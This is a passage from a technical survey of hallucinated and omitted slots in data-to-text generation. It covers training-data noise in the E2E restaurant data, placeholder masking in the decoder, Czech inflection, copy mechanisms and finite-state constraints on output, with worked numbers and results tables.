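Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, defend attention as an explanation. They found that translation models often attend to uninformative source tokens, and that this regulates how much the next word depends on the source rather than on the words already written. Heavy attention to a full stop might then mean that the decoder is mostly continuing its own text. This would fit the static attention in hallucinated translations, though it makes it harder to tell from an attention map which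 slots are in use.

A more useful measure compares the attention's contribution with what the word patterns alone would predict. In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) used biographies from WikiBio, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia's information boxes with the first sentence of the article. Given a box for Frank Lino that mentioned an FBI surveillance photo but no occupation, a standard generator called him "an American criminal defense attorney", although the article describes him as a member of a crime family.

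Tian and colleagues altered the network so that source information could reach the next word only through attention, and computed an attention score $A_t$ between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. Words that the input supported scored about 0.6 to 0.9. Hallucinated words scored 0.2 to 0.5, but so did ordinary template words such as "is" and "born". To separate these, they added $P_B$, the probability of the word under a language model trained to learn sentence templates and not facts:

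$$C_t=A_t+(1-A_t)\,P_B(y_t)$$

Suppose "is" and "attorney" both have an attention score of 0.3, and their template probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01. Their confidence scores are then 0.93 and 0.31, and only "attorney" looks suspicious.

For an existing generator, the simplest test is to intervene at the step where the error occurs. One can put all the attention on the price range and see whether "low" changes to "moderate". If it does, misplaced attention was at least part of the cause, and if it doesn't, the fault lies elsewhere. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses the same logic on small language models. Its experiments first confirm that 16% to 24% of the attention has moved, then look for the predicted change in behaviour. Without that confirmation, an unchanged output could mean that the intervention failed. Large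 models have many layers of attention, so it is usually easier to edit the MR in the prompt and see which edits remove the invented attribute.

### Training texts that do not match their inputs

A generator learns to imitate its training texts. If some of those texts mention family-friendliness when their meaning representations (MRs) don't, the generator learns to mention it without support from the input.

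Dušek and colleagues tested how much this matters by correcting the MRs in the E2E data and retraining the same generators. Using a slot-matching script, they measured an SER of 17.69% in the original training texts. For example, when a worker had written that Cotto was in the city centre instead of by the riverside and left out its price range, they changed the area in the MR and deleted the price. They also removed training examples whose corrected MRs appeared in the test set. This left 33,525 of the 42,061 texts, but the number of different MRs rose from 4,862 to 8,362.

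They also made two partly corrected versions. In one, they only deleted slots that the text did not express, which removed the missing-slot noise. In the other, they only added slots that the text expressed and the MR lacked, which removed the added-slot noise. The table gives results on the original test set, averaged over five training runs. All columns except the last are for TGen without its reranker.

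| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | SER | SER with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Fully corrected | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% | 0.12% |
| Only missing-slot noise removed | 0.14% | 2.26% | 0.22% | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Only added-slot noise removed | 0.01% | 13.08% | 0.00% | 13.09% | 3.09% |

Correcting the data reduced the SER by 94% without the reranker and by 97% with it. No reranker could have done as much alone, since even one that used the slot-matching script itself to choose among the candidates had an SER of 1.80% after training on the original data. The wording hardly suffered, as BLEU rose from 63.4 to 65.9 without the reranker and fell from 66.4 to 66.2 with it. A manual check of 100 reranked outputs for each version of the training data was consistent with the SER results. Annotators found 22 missing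 slots after training on the original data, 23 after removing only added-slot noise, one after removing only missing-slot noise, and none after full correction.

Nearly all of this improvement is in omissions. Without the reranker, full correction raised additions, or hallucinated slots, on this test set from about three per run to about nine. The corrected test set is more informative because it offers more chances to add something. On that set, additions fell from 0.34% to 0.17% after full correction and to 0.02% after removing only the added-slot noise, but rose to 0.43% after removing only the missing-slot noise. With the reranker, removing only the added-slot noise reduced additions from 0.40% to 0.05%, while removing only the missing-slot noise reduced them to 0.37%.

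Dušek and colleagues conclude that removing missing-slot noise has the main effect and reduces both kinds of error. This is right for the overall slot error rate (SER), but when the main aim is to stop hallucinated slots, the first thing to correct is attributes that appear in the training texts but not in their inputs. It is less clear why full correction produced more additions than removing added-slot noise alone. A generator that drops fewer slots writes more, which may give it more opportunities to add something.

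The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of noise, because the corrected training set also has far more varied MRs. Dušek and colleagues acknowledge that this variety could account for some of the gain. Better data also wasn't enough for every generator. SC-LSTM, which fitted the E2E data poorly, still had an SER of 29.37% after full correction, and its additions rose from 2.79% to 3.85%.

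Greedy decoding and beam search may help explain why noisy data led to so many omissions and so few additions. Suppose 60% of the training texts mention the area at a certain point, in three equally common wordings, and the other 40% end the sentence there. Each wording has a probability of 0.2 and the full stop has 0.4, so greedy decoding picks the full stop and leaves the area out, even though most texts include it. An attribute that only 5% of texts add is much less likely to be chosen over the full stop.

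Researchers on other tasks mostly report hallucination. Dušek and colleagues list image captioning, sports reports, machine translation and question answering, where earlier work blames over-reliance on common word combinations. They suggest that similar over-reliance could cause omissions in E2E, where the test meaning representations are longer than the training ones, which average only 5.52 slots.

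The tasks also differ in what counts as an error. An E2E text is supposed to express every slot, whereas a summary or a caption should leave things out, so most of its omissions don't count as errors. No fixed list like E2E's eight attributes limits what a biography might add. In WikiBio, 62% of the reference texts contain information that the box lacks. The reference for Frank Lino mentions the crime family and his later career as an informant, neither of which a generator could have learned from his box.

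There is also evidence that noise causes hallucination on WikiBio. Filippova scored every training example for unsupported content, sorted the examples into five levels, and put a tag for the level at the start of each input. She did not change the network or the texts. When the generator was given the tag for the cleanest level, raters judged 66% or 76% of its sentences fully faithful, depending on the scoring method, compared with 51% for the generator without tags. With the method that gave 66%, the sentences covered an average of 4.5 table cells, the same as without tags.

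Deleting noisy examples works less well. When Filippova trained on only the cleanest 20% of WikiBio, BLEU dropped from 41.0 to 31.9 and the texts covered less of the input. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports a hallucination rate of 0.74% after training on filtered data, against 4.20% for a standard encoder-decoder, but also describes the downside as large. Correcting the meaning representations, as Dušek and colleagues did, keeps most of the texts but requires a fixed list of slots and a script that can find them.

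Clean data doesn't fully prevent hallucination, since TGen still added a few slots after full correction. Tian and colleagues also note that hallucination can appear with cleaned reference texts, which they blame on wrong correlations the network learns between parts of the data.

To check whether the training data causes these additions, one can run the slot-matching script on the training pairs and calculate how often the text states each slot when the MR lacks it. If "family-friendly" tops both this list and the list of additions in the output, the data is a likely source. Retraining on corrected MRs is then the proper test. Someone who uses a large language model without further training should check the examples in the prompt, because a sentence that mentions an attribute missing from its MR shows the model that such additions are acceptable.

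### Stored knowledge that contradicts the input

A large language model was trained on text about many of the places and people it is asked to describe, and what it learned may conflict with the input. Kochelka and colleagues measured how much this affects faithfulness. Their 2,847 inputs consisted of true facts, altered facts with swapped entities, and fictional facts with invented entities. Nine models expressed each input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

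If stored knowledge interfered much, the altered inputs should have produced clearly worse texts. On the 912 facts that existed in all three versions, the average faithfulness grade given by Kimi K3 was 4.49 out of 5 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for altered ones. The 0.05-point difference between factual and altered inputs is statistically significant but tiny. Model size mattered far more. For factual inputs, the grades were 4.94 for the two largest models, 4.78 for the four medium ones and 3.80 for the three smallest. Much of that gap came from Upper Sorbian, which the smallest models could barely write.

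DeepSeek V4 Pro, grading the same texts, put the penalty for altered facts at 0.18 points, between three and four times Kimi's figure. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the study would have seemed to confirm that models resist inputs that conflict with what they have learned. Even Kimi's smaller figure may partly reflect bias in its grading. Kimi scored texts higher than human graders did, by 0.35 points on factual inputs but by only 0.16 on altered ones. That 0.19-point gap is several times the penalty Kimi found.

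The judges also labelled types of error, and the table shows the percentage of outputs they marked as containing unsupported information. Kochelka and colleagues had separately asked each model whether it took the input to be factual, fictional or altered. The three figures in each cell follow that order.

| Models | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.2 / 7.0 / 10.7 |
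| Medium | 1.3 / 2.4 / 2.2 | 6.9 / 9.1 / 15.2 |
| Small | 3.6 / 12.8 / 7.2 | 13.0 / 15.7 / 15.9 |

Both judges found fewer hallucinations in larger models, but they disagreed on whether a model's doubts about the input made any difference for the largest ones. The 12.8% for small models may reflect Tiny Aya's behavior more than any effect of fiction, because that one model called 78% of its inputs fictional and so supplied most of the outputs behind the figure.

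The small models classified only 33% to 36% of the inputs correctly, close to what guessing among three options would give, so they can hardly have been correcting facts that they did not recognise as false. DeepSeek V4 Pro classified 49% correctly when Kochelka and colleagues tried it as a generator, yet its grades for the three kinds of input differed by only 0.03 points. A model can apparently recognise many false inputs and still report them as given.

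Stored knowledge sometimes overrides the input. Besides correcting the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative changed the overall grade by only 0.01 points, and Llama 4 Scout's grade fell by 0.19.

These results come from models with reasoning switched off or set low, tested on inputs that contain false statements. Hallucinated slots usually appear where the input gives no value. A model that repeats a wrong date from the input might still fill in a missing price range from memory, and tests with altered facts don't measure that.

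To test whether a model states missing attributes because it learned them about specific places, one can remove a slot from the meaning representations (MRs) of well-known hotels or restaurants and generate each text twice, once with the real name and once with an invented one. If the missing attribute appears more often with the real names, and with the correct value, the model is probably drawing on what it learned. If it appears equally often with both, general word patterns are the more likely cause. Because a judge model may treat familiar and unfamiliar names differently, people should check a sample from each group.

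## Restricting output to placeholders for the input's slots

Constrained decoding can block the words a generator would use to express an invented price range, whatever caused the error, without changing the network. Placeholders are the easiest to block because a program can identify exactly which slot each one stands for.

### From training text to finished sentence

The method starts with delexicalisation. A program searches each training text for the values in its meaning representation (MR) and replaces them with placeholders. "Blue Spice serves Italian food in the riverside area" becomes "NAME serves FOOD food in the AREA area". The network trains on these texts, so it learns to write FOOD where a person would write "Italian" or "French". After generation, the program replaces each placeholder with its value from the current MR.

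Researchers first used delexicalisation to reduce the amount of training data they needed. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) applied it to about 5,000 sentences on San Francisco restaurants, which left only 248 distinct meaning representations (MRs). A network trained this way can also describe a restaurant it has never seen, because the name is filled in afterwards. For faithfulness, the main benefit is that the network outputs the placeholder FOOD instead of naming a cuisine, so it cannot change Italian food to French.

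The network can still write a placeholder for a slot that the MR lacks. To prevent this, the decoder needs a list of the placeholders it may use. Let $P$ be all the placeholders in the vocabulary $V$, $P_x$ the ones for slots in the MR *x*, and $U_t$ the ones already used before step *t*. The allowed tokens are all the ordinary words plus the unused placeholders from the MR:

$$A_t=(V\setminus P)\cup(P_x\setminus U_t)$$

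The masked softmax then shares out the probability among these tokens only:

$$\tilde p(y_t=w\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\exp(z_{t,w})}{\sum_{v\in A_t}\exp(z_{t,v})} & \text{if } w\in A_t\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The same rule works for any allowed set. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses it to make a model repeat a sentence word for word while adding annotations. In code, one sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax. With greedy decoding, the whole procedure is:

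```
values = the MR's placeholders, each with its value
unused = the set of placeholders in values
text   = empty

repeat
    scores = network(MR, text)
    for each placeholder p in the vocabulary
        if p is not in unused: scores[p] = -infinity
    if unused is not empty: scores[END] = -infinity    (optional)
    word = the token with the highest score
    remove word from unused, if it is there
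    add word to text
until word is END

replace each placeholder in text with its value
```

Removing a placeholder after use stops the generator from giving the area twice. *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (2020) does this because most responses mention each slot only once. If a longer text needs the restaurant's name again, the program can allow NAME a second time. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier generator that instead switched off a slot in the input once its placeholder had appeared.

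The optional line blocks the end marker until the text contains every placeholder, to guard against omissions. It needs a length limit, since decoding would otherwise continue forever if the network never generated one of the placeholders. With beam search, each partial sentence needs its own list of unused placeholders.

### What the mask does to ordinary words

Suppose the MR is name[Blue Spice], eatType[restaurant], area[riverside], and the decoder has generated "NAME is a". The MR has no food or price slot, so the program masks the FOOD and PRICE placeholders.

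| Next token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| FOOD | 0.40 | 0 |
| PRICE | 0.20 | 0 |
| AREA | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| restaurant | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| cheap | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The mask removes 0.60 of the probability. Rescaling divides each remaining probability by 0.40, so "cheap" rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The mask therefore makes it more likely that an ordinary word will state the attribute it was meant to exclude.

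The mask still helps overall. Before masking, this step had a 0.70 chance of stating an attribute missing from the MR, counting FOOD, PRICE and "cheap". After masking, the chance is 0.25. But the remaining error is harder to catch. If the decoder had written PRICE, the program would have found no value to substitute and could have rejected the sentence. "Cheap" needs no value, so the error goes unnoticed.

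If the mask removes a share *m* of the probability, it multiplies each allowed token's probability by 1/(1 − *m*), which is 2.5 at *m* = 0.60 and 10 at *m* = 0.90. The allowed tokens keep their order, so greedy decoding would choose "restaurant" here, while sampling would choose "cheap" a quarter of the time. The effect on the probability of a whole sentence is more complicated. Logging *m* at each step is useful because a high value means that the network gave a high probability to a slot that the MR lacks. A person or a second program should then check what it generated instead.

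Restrictions like this can fail in practice. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) describes a generator that was meant to mark each slot before expressing it and could not use the markers of slots absent from the input. It sometimes expressed an absent slot without marking it, especially when the input was unusual.

The word "cheap" is still in the vocabulary after delexicalisation partly because the program does not recognise every wording of a price. Also, some training texts mention a price that their MR lacks, so the program has no value to look for and leaves "cheap" in place. This second case is worse, because the network learns to write PRICE when the MR has a price and "cheap" when it doesn't, which is exactly when the mask blocks PRICE. Correcting the MRs before delexicalisation, as Dušek and colleagues did with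 the E2E data, helps to avoid this.

A network can also have the restriction built in, so that it trains under the same rule it will follow later. Zhao, Deng and Sun (2019), in *Easy-to-Hard*, did this for a system that turns database queries into questions. At each step, their network first sets a probability $p_{ph}$ of writing a placeholder at all. It then divides that probability among the named entities in the input, using attention weights $\alpha'_{tj}$ that add up to one:

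$$P(\text{placeholder } j)=p_{ph}\,\alpha'_{tj},\qquad P(\text{word } w)=(1-p_{ph})\,P_{vocab}(w)$$

An entity that is not in the input has no attention weight, so the network can't write a placeholder for it. Training on this formula, unlike adding a mask afterward, also gives the network practice at continuing a sentence when few placeholders are available.

The words around the placeholders can still be wrong. One query asked for the state capital of a place whose major export is apples. The network put "apple" in the right kind of place but got the rest of the question wrong, producing "what is the name of the country where the apple is located?" Zhao and colleagues found a missing relation in 53% of the faulty questions, a wrong relation in 32% and a wrong entity in 25%. Some questions had more than one error. Every entity came from the input, so the wrong ones were real values in the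 wrong position.

### Which slots a placeholder can cover

Delexicalisation works best for values that people copy word for word, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and postcodes. It doesn't work for yes/no slots such as familyFriendly. The slot's value is "yes", but the sentence says "family-friendly" or "welcomes children", so the program finds no "yes" to replace. Slots with the value "don't care", meaning that the user has no preference, cause the same problem. Wen and colleagues report that such slots often led to errors in their earlier generator, which relied on exact matches between slots and placeholders.

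Whether to use placeholders for values with many paraphrases is a matter of judgement. Juraska and colleagues used placeholders only for slots whose values always appear unchanged in the text, such as the name and the nearby landmark in the E2E restaurant data. They did not use them for slots whose values people phrase differently, such as "on the riverside" and "by the river". They accepted that this might cause more errors because they wanted the generator to vary its wording.

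That choice may have led to more slot errors. On a dataset of laptop descriptions, Juraska and colleagues' system had a slot error rate (SER) of 1.55%, against 0.79% for SC-LSTM, which used placeholders for many more slots. They attribute their higher rate to this difference. On television descriptions, though, their system had the lower rate, 1.67% against 2.31%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much placeholders help.

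This limit is serious for hallucinated slots. Nearly every E2E meaning representation includes a name, so a generator has little chance to invent one. If only the name, landmark and food have placeholders, the mask protects against an invented landmark or cuisine, but not against an invented price range, customer rating, area, venue type or claim to be family-friendly.

One could give familyFriendly a placeholder that stands for a whole phrase, such as "is family-friendly" or "is not family-friendly". The mask could then control the slot, but someone has to write the phrases, and the generated sentence has to have a place where they fit. Extending this approach far enough turns the generator back into a set of templates, which are safe but repetitive. The approach also fails if the network can still output "family-friendly" as an ordinary word, so the training texts must use the placeholder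 every time.

### Fitting the sentence to the value

A network that writes the placeholder FOOD has no information about the value that will replace it, so the final text can contain "a Italian restaurant", or "serves fast food food" when the value is "fast food". Juraska and colleagues mention a similar problem with accessories in the television data, where "remote control" needs an article and "3D glasses" doesn't.

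They solved this by putting grammatical information into the placeholders. "Italian" became `slot_vow_cuisine_food`, for a value that starts with a vowel and names a cuisine. "Fast food" became `slot_con_food`, for a value that starts with a consonant and does not name a cuisine. The network could then learn to write "an" before the first and omit "food" after the second. A mask is easy to add to this scheme. If the value is "Italian", the program allows the vowel-and-cuisine version and blocks the others.

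Another solution is to show the network the real values while it still writes placeholders. In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) compared such a generator with one that saw only the slot names. BLEU rose from 93.1 to 96.2 on one restaurant dataset and from 81.2 to 87.0 on another. They explain the gain by saying that the network can fit the nearby words to the value. The better generator also had a different encoder, which may account for part of the gain.

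Two values of the same type cause a different problem. If a system compares two restaurants, "NAME is cheaper than NAME" does not show which name goes where. Wen and colleagues merged repeated slots into one, but then the sentence can only mention one of the values. The usual solution is to number the placeholders. *Delexicalized Paraphrase Generation* (2020) replaces all slot names with SLOT1, SLOT2 and so on, which also lets a model handle slot types absent from its training data. The program can then match each placeholder to its value, but the mask allows both placeholders, so the network can still swap the two restaurants.

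### Czech, where the names change form

A program can insert most names into English text unchanged, but Czech nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence. The restaurant name Ananta becomes "Ananty", "Anantě", "Anantu" or "Anantou". Dušek and Jurčíček (2019), in *Neural Generation for Czech*, translated the San Francisco restaurant data into Czech, changed its setting to Prague, and found an average of 3.84 forms per value, excluding numbers.

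The value can also affect the words around it. In Czech, "two restaurants" is "2 restaurace", but "five restaurants" is "5 restaurací". "In Karlín" is "v Karlíně", but "in Malá Strana" is "na Malé Straně", which takes a different preposition. If the network has already written "v" before the placeholder, no form of Malá Strana will make the phrase correct.

Dušek and Jurčíček used TGen to write sentences with placeholders, then replaced each placeholder with a form of its value chosen from a list. They tried two ways of choosing, taking either the form most common in the training data or the one a small language model rated best for the sentence. In some versions, TGen wrote each word as a base form with a grammatical tag, such as "feminine, singular, accusative", and a program added the endings. The tag after a placeholder then narrowed the choice of forms. Other versions gave TGen the real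 values as input, as Sharma and colleagues had done.

The table shows the SER, which here compares the placeholders in the output with the slots in the input, and the number of errors that a manual check found in 100 sentences.

| TGen's input and output | SER | Errors of meaning | No form fits | Wrong form, most common | Wrong form, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot names only; full words | 0.70% | 8 | 11 | 57 | 25 |
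| Slot names only; base forms and tags | 1.85% | 12 | 11 | 45 | 6 |
| Real values; full words | 2.30% | 14 | 6 | 34 | 10 |
| Real values; base forms and tags | 3.08% | 15 | 4 | 34 | 4 |

The last version was the most grammatical, with the fewest wrong forms and the fewest placeholders that no form could fit, but it also had the most errors of meaning. Real values may make the task harder to learn from a small dataset, since each value appears much less often than its slot. TGen had a reranker here but no mask, so a mask could have removed any extra placeholders from all four versions.

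The first row also shows that a count of placeholders can miss many errors. The English original averages 2.25 slots per MR, so an SER of 0.70% comes to one or two errors in 100 sentences, but the manual check found eight. The samples are small, and the test MRs may be longer than average, but part of the gap probably comes from the slot for whether children are allowed, which the SER did not include because it had no placeholder.

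In *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, Kale and Roy (2020) argued for dropping placeholders and letting the network write the inflected names itself. They objected that placeholders require a complete list of inflected forms, which is hard to maintain for restaurants, films and people because new names keep appearing. They trained a model to translate between English and Czech on 57 million sentence pairs, then on the restaurant data. Its error rate was 1.9%, compared with 2.75% for Dušek and Jurčíček's system and 63% for a model without the translation training.

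These figures count only outputs that are missing a value from the input, so they don't measure additions. In a separate check, raters judged 97.5% of 200 outputs accurate, meaning that nothing contradicted the human-written text. The error rate for missing values was still lowest, at 0.95%, when Kale and Roy trained the same translation model to write placeholders, although this figure leaves out the step of choosing the right form.

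A model that writes out slot values itself can get unfamiliar ones wrong. On 100 new MRs with values that were not in the training data, the translation model expressed 91.5% of the 200 slots. It got all the phone numbers, postcodes and prices right, but only 70% of the restaurant counts. In one case it wrote 135 restaurants instead of the 15 in the input, an error that a placeholder would have prevented.

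A current language model could choose the Czech form when the program fills in a placeholder, so the program wouldn't need a complete list. But a language model would then be writing the value again, and the program would have to check that it wrote a form of the right name.

### Placeholders in larger models

Pretrained models made it possible to use placeholders outside small, fixed domains. *AutoTemplate* (Iso, 2022) gave a model a news article and a list of names that the summary had to include, each with its own placeholder, such as X for Japan and Y for Akihito. The model wrote a summary containing the placeholders, and a program replaced them with the names. Every summary in the evaluation included all the required names. A comparable system that wrote the names itself included all of them in 75% of summaries on one news dataset and 86% on another.

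When Iso used the same placeholder for every item, BLEU on sentences from Yelp reviews fell from 10.8 to 5.2. The model evidently has to distinguish the items it places, even though a program will insert the words.

The perfect score concerns omissions, and the test did not measure whether the summaries mentioned other names or facts. Iso notes that text outside the placeholders may still be unfaithful. The system also had no mask and learned from its training data to use the placeholders.

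A large language model can write placeholders without further training. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data as named fields and told them to write a field's name in double curly brackets in place of its value. For a basketball game, the model might write `{{visitor.city}}`, which a program would replace with "Portland". Their method, SymGen, also allows simple calculations, such as adding the scores of two quarters. The prompt includes the values, so the model can choose the right article before a placeholder.

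SymGen does not block references to missing fields. If the model refers to a price that the data lacks, the program prints "undefined". The system can detect this and try again, and it never shows the user an invented price. Between 0% and 4% of outputs contained at least one such failure, depending on the model and prompt. A constrained decoder could prevent these failures by allowing only existing field names inside the brackets.

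The references that did appear were nearly always right. Three of the researchers checked them in 20 basketball reports from each model and found 99.8% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. A script that searched finished reports for matching values linked only 35% to 46% of those values to the right field, because many basketball statistics share the same number. Having the model record its source while writing is therefore much easier than working it out later.

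When sixty people looked for errors in reports with and without the links, they decided 20% faster with the links but found no more of the errors. The method also lowered quality somewhat, as the basketball reports mostly scored lower on BLEU than ordinary output from the same models. These models are now old, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The main limitation applies to any model. As Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out, the text around a correct reference can still be wrong.

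*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) starts from a similar idea but lets the model write the numbers itself. The model links each number to an entry in the data, and the program that displays the text checks whether they match. Suppose the data gives the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.7%. If the model writes 5.7 with a link to that entry, the reader sees a verification mark. If it writes 6 with the same link, the mark appears only if the rules allow rounding to a whole number. A number without a link stays in the text unmarked, even if it is correct.

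Solatorio proves that no number gets the mark without matching an entry. This follows almost directly from the design, since the program marks a number only after finding a match. Getting the model to link its numbers is harder, and Solatorio lists as a risk that most of them stay unmarked if it doesn't. The method also checks only numbers. If a model invents a price of £20, the reader sees an unmarked figure, but the method can't check a claim that the restaurant is cheap.

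All these systems must take the list of fields from the current input. A fixed form that requires a price for every restaurant can cause the error that placeholders are meant to prevent. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen language models questions that the input could not answer, such as the mood of the replies to a post when no replies were visible. In free text, GPT-5.5 pointed out the missing data 98% of the time. When the answer format required a mood, the model made one up in all 40 trials. With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time.

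Letting models decline to answer was not enough to stop them from inventing answers. Usman gave five open models a token for declining and made sure the decoder always allowed it, but the models never used it in 203 trials on the three fields where most of the inventions occurred.

The optional rule in the pseudocode, which blocks the end marker until every placeholder has appeared, also forces the generator to fill fields. This is safe because each placeholder on the list has a value in the MR. If the list came from a fixed set of all eight restaurant slots, the rule would force PRICE into sentences about restaurants with no price in the MR. The program would then have nothing to insert, and a language model asked to fill the gap would have to hallucinate a price.

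## Restricting output to words found in the input

A mask on placeholders leaves every ordinary word available, so a generator that cannot write PRICE can still write "cheap". Blocking "cheap" requires a rule about ordinary words, for example that any word describing the restaurant must come from the MR. This idea grew out of work on copying, which researchers originally developed to get networks to write names they had rarely or never seen in training.

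### Copying while the vocabulary stays open

An ordinary sequence-to-sequence network treats "Cotto" in the input and "Cotto" in the output as unrelated symbols. It has to learn from examples that they go together, which is hard for rare names. A copy mechanism lets the network take the word from the input. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016) describes CopyNet, which mixes a generate mode that uses the general vocabulary with a copy mode that picks words from the input. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) uses a similar mixture to summarise news articles.

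In See and colleagues' version, the network computes a number $p_{gen}$ between 0 and 1 at every step from the context vector, the decoder's state and the previous word. This is the share of the probability that goes to the general vocabulary. The rest goes to the words of the input, in proportion to their attention weights:

$$P(w)=p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w)+(1-p_{gen})\sum_{j:\,x_j=w}\alpha_{tj}$$

The sum runs over the input positions *j* that hold the word *w*. In the earlier example, Cotto is a coffee shop with no price range in its MR. After the decoder has written "Cotto is a", the general vocabulary gives "cheap" a probability of 0.45 and "coffee" 0.27, and 0.7 of the attention is on "coffee". If $p_{gen}$ is 0.4, "coffee" gets 0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.53 and "cheap" gets 0.18. If $p_{gen}$ is 0.9, "coffee" gets 0.31 and "cheap" gets 0.41, so greedy decoding picks "cheap" and adds a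 price range that is not in the MR.

The function that produces $p_{gen}$ never reaches zero, so every word in the general vocabulary keeps some probability. Copying makes it easier for the model to output words from the input, but does not prevent it from outputting other words.

Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, measured how much copying helps on the E2E restaurant data. They trained the same network with a copy mechanism, with placeholders for the restaurant's name and the nearby landmark, with both, and with neither. They also made a harder split, in which four restaurant names appeared only in the test set. The SERs below cover the full test sets but exclude the familyFriendly slot. The other figures are percentages of input slots, based on one person's reading of 40 outputs per system.

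| Method | SER, original split | Added, original split | SER, new names | Wrong value, new names | Added, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.07% | 6.45% | 29.6% | 27.96% | 0% |
| Copying | 7.25% | 0% | 17.09% | 16.13% | 4.84% |
| Placeholders | 4.08% | 5.38% | 5.18% | 0% | 2.15% |
| Both | 4.56% | 2.15% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

Copying was meant to handle new names, but it helped a great deal with familiar names and much less with new ones. Given a coffee shop called Cocum, the network wrote "Fitzbillies", which occurs 2,371 times in the training data. The network could have used its attention to copy "Cocum", but it generated a name instead.

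The additions follow no clear pattern, and with only 40 outputs per system they could easily be due to chance. Shimorina and Gardent did find, though, that most occurred in texts for MRs with three slots, which make up only 2.5% of the MRs in the dataset. When they tried MRs with just two slots, fewer than any in training, all eight of their E2E models produced texts that mentioned three or four. A network that has learned how long a description should be will add content to reach that length, and a copy mechanism with an open vocabulary does not prevent this.

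Text copied from the input can still be wrong. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, found that summarisers like See and colleagues' end up mostly copying, yet still produce grammatical sentences with factual errors. They attribute these errors to attention that jumps wrongly from one part of the article to another, joining pieces that don't belong together.

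### Removing the general vocabulary

Giorgi, Bader and Wang (2022), in *A sequence-to-sequence approach for document-level relation extraction*, introduced seq2rel, a system that reads a text, usually a biomedical abstract, and lists the relations it describes. From a sentence that links variants in the estrogen receptor alpha (ESR1) gene to schizophrenia, it should output both names of the gene, a marker meaning "gene", the word "schizophrenia", a marker meaning "disease", and a marker for the relation between them. The decoder's own vocabulary holds only these markers and a few separators, so it has to copy everything else from the input. Giorgi and colleagues chose this design to prevent hallucinated names.

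The restriction improved F1 slightly. F1 combines the share of listed relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the system lists. On the validation set of a corpus about chemicals and the diseases they cause, F1 was 37.8 with the restriction and 35.5 without it. On Wikipedia articles, it was 40.8 with the restriction and 39.7 without it. Even without the restriction, the network could copy words from the input, and it had probably learned to do so for most names.

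The low scores also show that a closed vocabulary still allows many errors. Even with the restriction, only 41% of the relations that seq2rel extracted from the chemical corpus were correct under a strict test that required every name of each entity to match. The words all came from the abstract, but the system grouped them wrongly or linked the wrong entities. It copies one token at a time from anywhere in the abstract. This is necessary to extract "bladder tumours" from "bladder and liver tumours", but it also lets the system assemble names of entities that aren't in the abstract.

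Seq2rel can do without a general vocabulary because it outputs a list of relations, which needs no grammar. A sentence about a restaurant, however, needs words such as "is", "the" and "serves", which the MR does not supply.

### Common words plus pieces of the input

Goyal, Dymetman and Gaussier (2016), in *Natural Language Generation through Character-Based RNNs with Finite-State Prior Knowledge*, had already built a generator that allows for those words. It uses Wen and colleagues' data on San Francisco hotels and restaurants and writes one character at a time. There are only about 50 characters, and each appears constantly in the data, so the network can learn to copy a name letter by letter without placeholders.

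On its own, this network also misspells names and invents new ones. It wrote "the hotel des artea hotel" for the Hotel des Arts and "mimmmmey" for a restaurant named Yummy Yummy. Goyal and colleagues therefore combined it with a finite-state automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that are each labeled with a character. The automaton accepts a string if some path along the arrows spells it.

The automaton has one central state, where every path starts and ends. A path can spell any of about 500 common words, which are all the words in the dataset's sentences except names, addresses and the like. It can also jump to any character of the meaning representation (MR), follow the text from there, and return to the centre at any point. The automaton therefore accepts any sequence of common words and substrings of the input.

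To combine the two, the program multiplies the network's probability for each next character *c* by the automaton's, then rescales:

$$p(c\mid c_1,\ldots,c_t,x)\;\propto\;a(c\mid c_1,\ldots,c_t,x)\;b(c\mid c_1,\ldots,c_t,x)$$

Here *a* is the network and *b* is the automaton. The method comes from *Log-Linear RNNs* (Dymetman and Xiao, 2016), which proposed *b* as a general way to give a network prior knowledge. If *b* is zero for a character, the generator cannot write that character. When *b* only allows or forbids characters, the formula amounts to the masked softmax, except that Goyal and colleagues also kept the automaton during training.

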